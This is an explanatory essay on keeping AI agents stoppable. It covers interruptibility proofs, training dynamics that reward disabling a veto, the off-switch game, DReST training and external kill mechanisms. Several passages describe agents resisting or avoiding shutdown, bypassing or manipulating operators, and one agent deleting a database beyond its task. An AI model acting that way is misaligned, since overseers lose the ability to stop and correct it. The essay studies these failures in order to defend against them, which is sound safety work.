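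Even where the proofs hold, they guarantee less than an operator might hope. Orseau and Armstrong treat the interruption mechanism as part of the agent rather than its environment, so they assume that pressing the button works. Their agent has no reason to break the button or to avoid breaking it, so it will drive over the button's cable if that is the shortest path to its goal.

The results do prove, however, that a very capable agent need not resist interruption. An ideal agent that learns to behave optimally in every deterministic computable world can still be safely interruptible, though no real computer could run such an agent. Anyone who claims that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being switched off has to explain why this one doesn't.

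### Several agents learning at once

An agent can also learn from interruptions of another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility* illustrates this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in front, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. Bob, behind him, never interrupts. Adam doesn't brake when Bob's car is very close, because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car loses a little reward for following too closely but gains more from the higher speed, so it learns to tailgate. Adam's brake still works, but he no longer dares to use it, even when there is snow on the road.

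Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm would not solve this, because each car treats the other's behaviour as part of the world. The original definition doesn't carry over either, because it compares the agent with the best possible policy, and with several learners there may be no single best policy. The paper's definition therefore requires instead that interruptions do not prevent exploration and that each update, given the current estimates, situation and actions, does not depend on whether interruptions occur.

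Q-learning meets both conditions if every agent observes what all the others do. If each agent sees only its own actions, Q-learning fails even in very simple games, because the agents learn one another's interrupted behaviour. The paper's remedy is to tell the agents when an interruption occurs and to remove the affected experiences from their training data. This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single agent, because when a group could settle into several stable patterns, interruptions may still affect which one it settles into.

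### What carries over to language models

Developers commonly train language-model agents with policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. These methods sample several attempts at a task, score each attempt as a whole, and make the choices in the better attempts more likely. In GRPO, a widely used version, an attempt counts as better if it scores above its group's average. GRPO does not estimate a value for each action, so the fix that works for Sarsa, using the chosen action in the update formula instead of the executed one, does not apply.

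Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task, scoring 1 if it finishes and 0 if it doesn't. In two attempts it starts the task directly, and the operator vetoes one of them. In the other two it first makes the veto ineffective, then finishes the task. The average score is 0.75, so relative to that average each finished attempt counts as +0.25 and the vetoed one as −0.75. The direct attempts total −0.5 and the obstructive ones +0.5, so the training update makes obstruction more likely.

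Language-model agents also tend to produce the wrong kind of record. After a veto, the record contains the model's request followed by a refusal, so the veto appears as an ordinary event following the model's chosen action. Unless the developers intervene, the model will learn about vetoes the same way it learns about broken links and full disks.

Developers could leave vetoed attempts out of training. In the example, the three remaining attempts all score 1, so training no longer favours obstruction. But Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce another bias. Suppose honest work succeeds in 80% of attempts, and a forbidden shortcut always succeeds unless the operator vetoes it, which happens half the time. If vetoed attempts count as failures, the shortcut averages 0.5, compared with 0.8 for honest work. Dropping those attempts raises the shortcut's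 average to 1, so the agent learns to keep trying it, although it no longer learns to avoid the veto. Q-learning behaves the same way in the oversight task, and the problem seems hard to avoid as long as a veto affects training only by removing reward. Methods such as DReST training change the reward itself.

There is little direct evidence on policy gradients. Leike and colleagues class them as not safely interruptible, and A2C, which learned to press the button, is a policy-gradient method. Langlois and Everitt tested a basic policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, but only on a single-step task. The agent picks one of three options worth 1, 0 and −1, and an override makes the options it favours less likely to be executed. REINFORCE ended with an average reward of −0.54. Q-learning, which ignored the override, got −0.46, and the evolution strategy, which adapted to it, got 0.55. So REINFORCE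 neither ignored the override nor earned as much as it could have under it, and Langlois and Everitt leave the precise description of its behaviour to later work. The arithmetic of the four attempts shows the direction of the updates, but it does not show that policy gradients always find the policy with the highest reward.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the grid worlds into text and gave them to language models. They tested four existing models in the off-switch world but did not train any models in it. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps, seeing the grid and the list of moves but no explanation of the symbols. The safety score counts only the reward from episodes without an interruption.

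| Model | Safety score | Reward received |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −45.9 | −46.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | −17.8 | −33.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 30.4 | −8.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 41.3 | −1.6 |

Neither the low scores nor the highest score is good evidence of whether a model resists interruption. An agent that wanders for all 50 steps gets −50, so GPT-4.1-mini mostly failed to reach the goal. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored highest, but it let itself be interrupted only because it didn't recognize the interruption. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it mistook the interruption cell for an item to collect, walked into it, and concluded after being stopped that it must have picked the item up.

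Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO. They did not train on the off-switch world, so their study does not show whether such training teaches a language model to press the button. The most similar task they used has a forbidden shortcut. Taking it loses the model 30 points of reward if a supervisor is present, which is half the time, and nothing otherwise. The safety score subtracts the 30 points either way. The largest model reached a reward of about 40 and a safety score of about 25, though training stopped before it had fully settled. That 15-point gap is what would result if the model took the shortcut every time the supervisor was away. Neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor a finer division of credit between steps changed the outcome in a smaller model. These results are a reason to expect trouble with off-switches too,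 though a missing penalty differs from a switch that the agent can disable.

### Situations that training never covered

An agent may leave its off-switch alone in every situation it meets in training, but it will later meet new ones. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argue in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* that, under assumptions they list, an agent in a new situation will probably avoid being shut down.

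Krakovna and Kramar start from the fact that many goals can explain the same behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels with the coin at the far end may have learned to fetch coins or to run to the end. Both goals fit everything it did in training, and they lead to different behaviour only when somebody moves the coin. In the experiment the paper cites, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar define an agent's "training-compatible goals" as all those under which its behaviour in training was the best possible, and they assume that the agent has learned one of these at random.

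Now the agent reaches a new situation where it can accept shutdown or carry on. One goal that makes shutdown the better choice gives a reward of 30 for the shutdown state, 2 for staying in a laboratory and 1 for staying at a loading dock. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward collected at every step is worth ten times as much as the same reward collected once. The laboratory is worth 20 and the dock 10, so the agent accepts shutdown, which is worth 30. If the rewards for shutdown and the laboratory are swapped, staying in the laboratory is worth 300 and shutdown is worth 2, so the agent carries on. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and the dock has a similar effect. The agent never saw any of these places in training, so the swapped goals fit its training just as well as the original.

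Every goal that favours shutdown is therefore matched by two that favour avoiding it. If the agent can keep returning to n places, each such goal is matched by n others, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. That is at least two thirds for two places and 90% for nine. This happens because the agent can benefit from a place many times but can be shut down only once.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that training is equally likely to produce each of the goals the theorem counts. If training were 100 times as likely to produce a goal that leads the agent to accept shutdown as any one of the nine paired goals that lead it to avoid shutdown, the chance of avoidance would be 9 in 109, or about 8%. Nobody knows the real ratio for a large network, and training the agent to stop on command is presumably an attempt to raise it. Krakovna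 and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that no reward is negative, that the discount factor is high, and that the agent cannot reach any situation from training once it is in the new one. The last assumption would fail for an office agent that meets a new kind of stop request while working with familiar files and tools.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects more broadly that arguments of this type need substantial further assumptions and evidence to support the claim that AI threatens human existence. For example, an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Staying in operation may serve one of these goals but not the set as a whole, so predicting what the agent will do requires knowing which goals it has and how it weighs them.

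This objection counts against a general prediction of catastrophe. Someone building an override for a purchasing agent needs only the much weaker premise that, without substantial intervention, some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. Thorstad does not expect sceptics to dispute that premise.

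## Objectives that give the agent no reason to prevent a stop

Learning rules that ignore interruptions leave the agent's objective unchanged. A designer can instead change the objective so that even an agent that pursues it perfectly gains nothing by preventing a stop. Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" in 2015 for an agent that accepts correction. Under their definition, as quoted in Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023), a corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair a broken stop button, or at least to report the fault, and any new agents it creates must also be corrigible. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists two further requirements from Soares and colleagues' work. The agent must not cause its own button to be pressed, and it must otherwise carry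 out its task, which excludes agents that shut themselves down instead of working.

### Compensating the agent for a stop

The oldest proposal, utility indifference, pays the agent for the reward that a stop takes away. The agent receives its ordinary reward R_N if nobody orders a stop. If the operator orders one, it receives R_S + f, where R_S is a reward for shutting down properly and f is the compensation:

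f = E[R_N | no stop ordered] − E[R_S | stop ordered].

In the earlier example, where a completed task earns 1 and the operator blocks 30% of attempts, the compensation is 1 − 0 = 1, so the agent's expected reward is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (0 + 1) = 1. Disabling the stop button would also give it 1, minus the effort. At best, the method removes the incentive to obstruct, however often the operator presses the button.

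The calculation works because the compensation cancels the stop out of the agent's plans, leaving E[R_N | no stop ordered]. The agent therefore plans as if nobody could ever stop it, and has no reason to keep the stop button working. If the button's cable breaks and reporting the fault would reduce the agent's reward by 0.05, it has no reason to report it. It also has no reason to avoid handing work to a second agent that nobody can stop.

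An indifferent agent may provoke a stop. Suppose one plan is worth 1 if completed, and the operator stops it 30% of the time. Another is worth 1.2 if completed, but it alarms the operator, and she stops it 99% of the time. If the designer calculates the compensation separately for each plan, the agent values them at 1 and 1.2, chooses the alarming one and hardly ever finishes it. The compensation also has to be exact. If the designer gives 1.1 where 1 is correct, the agent gets an extra 0.1 from each stop, so it has a reason to get itself stopped. With compensation of only 0.9, the agent has a reason to prevent the stop.

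A later version, causal indifference, makes the agent prepare for a stop. Carey and Everitt write its objective as

E[R_N | do(no stop ordered)] + E[R_S | do(stop ordered)],

where "do" means that the calculation fixes the operator's decision by hand, whatever the agent did beforehand. They let R_S be a penalty of k for failing to shut down. If an unstoppable helper would raise the value of the task from 1 to 1.2 and k is 10, using the helper scores 1.2 − 10 = −8.8. Working without it scores 1 + 0 = 1, so the agent does without. But the alarming plan still beats the ordinary one by 1.2 to 1, because the agent's influence on the operator's decision does not enter the sum. For the same reason, the agent gains nothing by telling the operator what she needs to know to decide well.

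### Making the agent unsure what the operator wants

An indifferent agent has no reason to prevent a stop, but it doesn't benefit from one. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for an agent that would keep its off switch because the switch helps it. In their game, a robot considering an action can take it without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the operator to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the operator, but only the operator knows what that is.

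Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 to the operator with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Asking an operator who always decides correctly is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average, because she allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such an operator is never worse than acting without asking or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks both benefit and harm are possible, even if it is 99% sure of benefit.

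This works only if the operator's decision gives the robot information. If she stopped it half the time at random, asking would be worth 0.5, less than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a stop to a lightning strike. An agent whose training record shows vetoes only as lost reward cannot distinguish an informed veto from a random stop.

Real operators fall somewhere in between. If the operator makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

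7 × (1 − e) − 6 × e = 7 − 13e,

which exceeds 1 as long as e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. The robot will therefore defer to an operator who is only slightly better than a coin. But if it believes that the action is good with probability 0.95, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring 9.5 − 10.5e, and the threshold falls to about 0.095. The table continues the series.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of asking a perfect operator | Highest error rate at which it defers |
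|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.020 |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.002 |

Deference thus depends on how accurate the operator is and how uncertain the agent is. The more confident the agent, the more accurate the operator has to be. The flat error rate is a simplification, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people err less when more is at stake. The argument requires neither assumption, because *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of error.

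If the operator wrongly allows a harmful action, the robot is no worse off than if it had never asked, but if she wrongly refuses a good one, it loses 10. The robot with 0.95 confidence defers to an operator who lets half of all harmful actions through but never refuses a good one, because asking her is worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9. It bypasses an operator who catches every harmful action but refuses 15% of the good ones, because asking her is worth only about 8.1. The robot therefore stops deferring first to cautious operators, whom most employers would prefer. Asking an operator who approves everything is worth exactly as much as not asking, so the robot goes ahead without her if waiting reduces its payoff at all.

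Sometimes an agent should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible. But the agent decides whether to defer using its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose an action is worth 10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and stopping is worth 0. The action is good with probability 0.7, but the agent believes the probability is 0.95, and the operator errs 20% of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 8.5 and asking is worth 7.4, so it acts without asking. The true values are 1 and 4.4. The agent bypasses the operator because of the same overconfidence she should have corrected.

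Making the agent doubt everything does not fix this. If the robot puts the chance of a good action at only 0.5 when it is really 0.95, and the operator errs 40% of the time, the robot calculates that asking is worth −1. It therefore switches itself off and gives up an action worth 8.5. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra doubt made the robot less valuable to its user, and that its value fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

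### What the off-switch game takes for granted

In the game, the operator is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide. If the first robot could find out whether its action is good through a search that lowers its payoff by 0.5, searching would be worth 6.5, which is more than asking any operator who errs more than about 4% of the time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference is "hostage to the information architecture as well as to calibration", where calibration means how well the agent's confidence matches the facts.

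A related problem arises when the agent has information the operator lacks. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown. An agent that has read a test report the operator hasn't seen may expect her to decide wrongly, and it may be right. *The Veto Variable* also cites work by Milli and colleagues in which an agent can serve an imperfect person better by acting on its estimate of what that person wants than by following orders. These results are a reason not to let the agent's own estimate determine whether a stop takes effect.

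The off-switch game's most basic assumption is that the agent is already trying to do what is good for the operator. *Corrigibility Transformation* calls satisfying it a difficult open problem. A purchasing agent trained with a reward of 1 per completed order has a different aim, and no uncertainty about it that the operator could resolve, so the off-switch game gives it no reason to wait.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that even an agent with the right aim will stay under an imperfect operator's supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what she wants. If the first robot stored only its average estimate of +1, for example, acting would be worth 1 and asking 1 − e, so it would never ask an operator who made any mistakes. Standard neural networks produce single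 estimates of this kind. Benavoli and colleagues add that the usual way of collecting human preferences makes people look less reliable than they are. Someone forced to choose between two answers she cannot compare may choose differently next time, and the agent will treat the inconsistency as error.

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the stop command itself strict priority instead of relying on doubt. The agent first compares its options by whether they obey the command, and considers the task only to break ties. With an ordinary penalty of 100 for disobeying, an agent would still carry on if the task were worth 150, whereas with strict priority it would stop however much the task was worth. The drawback is that even the smallest reduction in the risk of disobedience also outranks the whole task. An agent that could never be certain it had missed no command might therefore keep checking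 for messages instead of doing the task.

### Agents that defer alone but not together

An agent that defers when it works alone may stop deferring when it works alongside another agent. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) illustrates this with two agents that each control an advertising campaign. Each agent can launch its campaign, scrap it, or let the marketing manager decide. The manager knows what each campaign is worth but sometimes chooses wrongly, more often when little is at stake. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, but is quite uncertain about both. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's.

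If the other campaign is scrapped, each agent prefers asking, worth 0.49, to launching, worth 0.48. The expected values change when both campaigns are in play. Each cell gives agent 1's estimate first and agent 2's second.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10 / 0.10 | 0.41 / 0.03 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.40 |

Agent 1 does better by launching, whether agent 2 launches or asks. Given that agent 1 launches, agent 2 does better by launching too. So both bypass the manager, although each expects a worse result than if both had asked. Asking would let the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which the asking agent believes would lose money, and launching first prevents this.

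Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the values of the agents' actions add up, any number of agents that defer alone also defer together. A small departure from a plain sum is enough to break this. With the uncertainty used in the example, an agent defers as long as it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. If it expects 0.4, and the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, its contribution rises to 0.55 and it stops deferring.

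The advertising agents start very close to that limit, at 0.48, so the example shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is. Agrawal and colleagues report finding the same failure for many other ways of combining the agents' results. Their agents choose simultaneously and cannot communicate, and communication could make the problem better or worse. Still, checking that each agent waits for approval is not enough to show that the team will.

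### Preferences only between runs of equal length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from a theorem that makes the problem look hopeless. As Thorstad summarises it, an agent that satisfies six assumptions about consistent choice will reliably prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what happens when the button isn't pressed. If it prefers what happens after a press, it will press the button itself. Thorstad objects that the theorem doesn't include a request to stop. His dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request can change what an agent expects to happen if it carries on, and the agent may also care about respecting the request.

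That objection matters for agents that care what people want. Thornley's own proposal is meant to work for agents that don't, by removing the preference the theorem depends on. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. The agent reliably picks the better of two ways to spend ten minutes, but it has no preference between running for ten minutes and running for twenty, which in practice means it chooses between them at random.

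Thornley has proved that this pattern, with some further conditions, leads to a rule for uncertain situations. For each possible length l, let u(X | l) be the value of option X if the run turns out to have that length. The agent chooses X over Y if

Σₗ u(X | l) > Σₗ u(Y | l).

Thornley's rule ignores the probabilities of the different run lengths, so the agent gains nothing by making a long run more likely. Suppose an agent that leaves its stop button alone receives a reward of 2 if the operator stops it early and 10 if she lets it finish, each with probability 0.5. By giving up 1 unit of reward in either case, it can cut the chance of an early stop to 0.1. An ordinary agent compares an expected reward of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 for leaving the button alone with 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2 for obstructing the stop, so it obstructs. An agent that follows Thornley's rule compares the unweighted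 sums, 2 + 10 = 12 and 1 + 9 = 10, so it leaves the button alone.

This result depends on the agent losing 1 unit of reward by obstructing. If it lost nothing, the sums would be equal and the agent might obstruct or not. If disabling the button made the work easier, the agent would disable it. The rule also applies only when both options leave the same lengths possible, so it does not cover an act that makes an early stop strictly impossible. It also does not forbid the agent from starting a second agent that keeps running after the first has stopped.

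### Training with DReST

Cullen and colleagues train for this pattern with a reward called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same small world many times in a row without remembering earlier rounds. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1, which the team set to 0.9.

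In one of their worlds, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown and reach a coin worth 4 instead. Dividing by m makes the two equal, since 2/2 = 4/4 = 1, so the larger coin gives the agent no reason to choose the longer run. In round 1, either choice earns 1. In round 2, repeating the same length earns 0.9^(1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.95, and changing earns 0.9^(0 − 0.5) ≈ 1.05. Without a memory, the agent cannot alternate on purpose, so its best option is to choose at random. Over the team's 32 rounds, always choosing the same length earns about 15.9, while choosing between the two lengths with equal probability each time earns about 32.7 on average.

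The team scores agents on two measures. "Neutrality" is the randomness of the agent's choice of run length, −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l), which is 0 for an agent that always makes the same choice and 1 for an agent that chooses between two lengths with equal probability. "Usefulness" is the share of coins the agent collects out of those it could have reached in a run of the length it chose. Any policy that maximizes DReST reward also maximizes both measures, according to a theorem from the original work on the method.

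Cullen and colleagues trained agents on 976 grid worlds of up to five by five cells and tested them on 200 new ones. They used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps each. Neutrality on the new worlds was 0.75 for PPO and 0.77 for A2C. An agent with two lengths to choose from would score 0.75 if it chose one of them about 79% of the time, so these agents were far from indifferent. Their usefulness was about 0.75, which was 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) higher than that of agents trained to collect coins in the ordinary way. The team had not expected a gain. The ordinary agents did better on the training worlds, and the team suggests that acting partly at random kept its own agents from memorising those worlds.

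The team also fine-tuned language models on text versions of such choices. In later experiments, it used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 questions of a kind not used in training. Each question offered a way to make an early shutdown less likely. As in the button example, taking that option raised the expected score but lowered the score for every given length.

| Model | Mean probability of influencing shutdown, before | After DReST | Questions where influencing was the likeliest answer, before | After DReST |
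|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.30 | 59% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.42 | 0.23 | 53% | 0% |

The last two columns show near-complete success for a model that always gives its most likely answer. Deployed models often pick answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, and Qwen would then still influence its shutdown about three times in ten on these questions. Under the rule, a model should influence shutdown when doing so would raise its score for every length. Llama became reluctant to do so even in those cases, so it may have learned to avoid such answers rather than to be neutral. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, DReST cut the rate at which the model chose to influence a human overseer from 91% to 47%. All of these tests used multiple-choice questions, so they do not show how the models would respond to a stop command in the middle of a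 job.

Thorstad objects to the measure of usefulness. In the world with two coins, an agent that always takes the larger coin collects 4, and one that chooses between the two with equal odds averages 3, yet both score 1 for usefulness. If the larger coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51, and the scores would still be equal. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who doesn't pay his taxes because he reasons that he will be better off not paying, whether or not he goes to jail. The man ignores his own influence on whether he goes to jail. Thorstad calls the lost performance a "safety tax" and notes that it has no upper limit.

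Cullen and colleagues concede that the expected number of coins is closer to what people normally mean by usefulness. But to do well on that measure, an agent would have to prefer the longer run, and they want to remove that preference. They rely on a separate argument by Thornley that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, and they intend to test it. The size of the tax probably depends on the job. If the operator alone decides when the agent stops, a neutral agent loses little, because it still does its best with whatever time it gets. It loses more in jobs where it has to keep itself running. For example, if a flat battery counts as a shutdown, a neutral robot would give up nothing to recharge its battery.

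### Protecting the decision to stop

An agent that never touches its button can still talk the operator out of pressing it. Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. It could open a new window after the user closes the old one, but it could also steer the conversation so that the user never wants to leave. They define a property called shutdown instructability, which rules out both. It has three conditions:

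- Obedience: the agent shuts down whenever the operator asks, or P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is the request and S = 0 the shutdown. Any agents it has created must shut down too.
- Vigilance: the agent's behaviour leaves the operator in a position where she asks for shutdown whenever, on the information she has, carrying on would be worse than stopping.
- Caution: stopping the agent does no harm on average, or E[U if stopped] ≥ 0, where U is the value of the outcome to the operator.

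Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions (obedience, vigilance and caution) is never harmful on average. Suppose continuing is worth +4 half the time and −6 the other half, and stopping is worth 0. A vigilant operator stops an obedient agent in the bad cases, so the average is +2. If the agent hides the bad cases from her, she never stops it and the average is −1. The average is also −1 if the agent hides nothing but has made itself so indispensable that stopping it is worth −10, because she is then right to accept the −6. The caution condition rules out this last case.

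Instructability also protects an operator who changes her mind. Carey and Everitt compare an instructable agent with one that works out what the operator wants and shuts down when it should, whatever she says. Their chatbot could do the latter by manipulating users into asking for the opposite of what they want, then doing the opposite of what they ask. The results would be good until a user just wanted the chatbot to obey, and then it would fail her every time. They prove that the operator stays in control through such changes if and only if the agent is obedient and she is vigilant, as long as the changes don't make her less vigilant.

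The agent must not threaten, deceive or withhold information to avoid shutdown, but it may still manipulate the operator's mood or her decisions about other things if it does enough good to make up for it. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant operator would not stop it, because she is better off on balance.

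None of the earlier objectives meets all three conditions without strong assumptions. Both forms of indifference assume that an agent with no interest in the operator's decision will leave her vigilant, which the alarming plan and the unreported fault give little reason to expect. An agent that learns the operator's values, as in the off-switch game, meets the conditions only in restricted circumstances. Carey and Everitt therefore propose writing the conditions into the objective, so that the agent maximises reward only among policies that satisfy all three. The mathematics is sound, but checking vigilance and caution requires knowing what is good for the operator, and a designer who could specify that would have much less need of an override.

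Carey and Everitt suggest approximations such as training the agent to explain the consequences of its plans, having other AI systems debate those plans in front of the operator, and rewarding the agent for keeping its effects small or reversible. How close these come is unknown, and the standard is strict. An operator who misses one problem in ten is not vigilant in their sense, even if the agent is completely honest.

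Obedience is easier to define, since it can be judged from behaviour without knowing anyone's values. But the designer still has to specify what counts as shutting down, including which state is safe and which delegated work must also stop. Carey and Everitt would have the agent end its influence on the world and hand back control responsibly. If the agent runs an electricity network, for example, someone must be ready to take over.

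## Enforcing a veto outside the agent

Software or equipment between the agent and the world can enforce a veto whatever the agent's policy chooses, provided the agent has no power over that software or equipment. This avoids relying on the agent to obey, which matters because nobody can yet prove that a large neural network has learned a policy of stopping when told. The designer has to know everything the agent can do and where the operator can cut it off.

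### Asking and removing power

Linux offers both kinds of stop. An administrator can send a program a request to terminate. The program may save its work and exit, or it may ignore the request if its author wrote it to. If it keeps running, the administrator can send a kill signal. The operating system then stops the program without giving it a chance to respond. A file it was writing may be left half finished.

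An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Typing "stop" into the agent's chat window only sends the model a request, and the model may answer that it has stopped. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that the instruction achieves little while the agent can still use its tools. The operator can enforce the stop by making the harness refuse all further tool calls, however the model interprets the message.

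Asking the agent to stop is still useful, because it may be the only part of the system that can leave a half-finished job in a safe state. The harness can refuse new jobs at once and give the agent a short time to finish or undo the current one. This is safer than having the operator ask first and remove the agent's ability to act five seconds later, because an agent that acts every two seconds could complete three more actions in that time.

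### Where a veto can take effect

The earliest point to enforce a veto is the tool call, the request a model outputs to have an email sent or a command run. A gateway can check each call against a list of rules within milliseconds, or hold it until the operator decides. This is the best place to block one action while the agent carries on with the rest, and nothing needs reversing because the blocked action never happens. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, the security researcher Jim Sherlock also recommends using the gateway to watch for sudden bursts of calls, unusually large data requests and repeated refusals. But a gateway cannot stop calls that the tools have already accepted, or anything that bypasses it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that coding agents run command-line tools with all the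 permissions of their user. If the gateway allows such an agent to run any command, the agent can use that one tool to do what many forbidden tools do.

The operator can also revoke the agent's credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give it access to other services). Revocation works wherever the agent is running and covers any copies that use the same credentials. The agent and any jobs it has already started keep running, and it can still use any credentials that weren't revoked. Some services check every request with the issuer, so revocation takes effect at the next request. Others accept a token until it expires, often about an hour after it was issued. An agent that makes a request every two seconds can make 1,800 requests during the life of a one-hour token, or 150 if the token lasts five minutes.

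Limiting a credential in advance can be better than revoking it. Vallas, in *Containing AI agents of chaos*, describes an agent at the company PocketOS that wiped the customer database and its backups in nine seconds, using a credential with far more access than its task needed. An operator who takes 20 seconds to stop an agent would have been too late. A credential without the right to delete would have blocked the command even if nobody was watching. (Vallas works for a company that sells physical disconnection, and draws the lesson that software shouldn't be the last barrier.)

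Cutting the network connection takes seconds if somebody has prepared the firewall rule. This keeps the agent from reaching other machines, but it doesn't stop the agent from deleting files on its own machine or cancel jobs that other machines have already accepted. Most language-model agents also need the network to reach their model, and without the model the harness can finish only the steps it already has. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that blocking a single model provider may not be enough, because the harness can switch to another. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That may be true of a harness that could be running anywhere, but stopping an agent is much easier for a company that knows which machines its agents use.

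Ending the harness process usually takes less than a second and stops the agent from choosing any further actions. Programs the agent started, scheduled jobs, and agents on other machines may keep running. Many servers restart failed programs automatically, so the operator also has to switch off automatic restarts. Anything the harness kept only in memory is lost, possibly including the record of what it had delegated.

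Cutting a machine's power stops everything running on it, including other people's work, but doesn't stop anything running elsewhere. In a robot, the operator can cut power to the motors and leave the computer running, but the robot may not stop at once. A vehicle moving at 2 metres per second that brakes at 1 metre per second squared takes two seconds and two metres to stop, and without brakes it would roll further. An arm holding a heavy load may drop it when the power is cut. Machine builders therefore often brake under power before cutting it.

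### Three payments and one stop

Suppose a purchasing agent sends a supplier €4,000 at 10:00. It also puts a €6,000 payment in the payment queue for release at 10:05, and hands a €9,000 invoice to a helper agent, which has its own credential and runs on another server. At 10:02 the operator says stop.

| Mechanism | Sent, €4,000 | Queued, €6,000 | Delegated, €9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the purchasing agent's tool calls | No effect | No effect | No effect |
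| Revoke its credential | No effect | Stops it if the queue checks again at release | Stops it if the helper's access depends on that credential |
| Cut its network connection | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| End its process | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Cut power to its server | No effect | Stops it if the queue runs there | No effect |
| Cancel the queue entry | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
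| Revoke the helper's credential | No effect | No effect | Stops it if the helper has not yet submitted it |
| Hold all payments from the account | No effect | Stops it | Stops it |

All €19,000 could leave the account even if every mechanism aimed at the purchasing agent worked perfectly. The operator should first put a hold on the account, because both remaining payments have to pass through it. The operator should then stop the purchasing agent, so that it creates no more payments, and after that the helper.

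A stop can't undo the payment already sent. If the bank hasn't completed it, the company may be able to cancel it. Otherwise, the company will usually have to ask the supplier for the money back. Either way, it will need to correct its accounts.

The operator has three minutes to cancel the queued payment. No money has moved, but the accounts may already show the invoice as paid. If the operator cancels, somebody has to correct the accounts, or the supplier may never receive money the company owes.

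The delegated payment is the easiest to miss, because the operator may not know it exists. If the only record of it is in the purchasing agent's memory, ending the process erases that record. The harness should therefore log every delegation on a separate machine. Revoking the helper's credential blocks the payment, but the helper may try again once it regains access, so the operator must also cancel its task.

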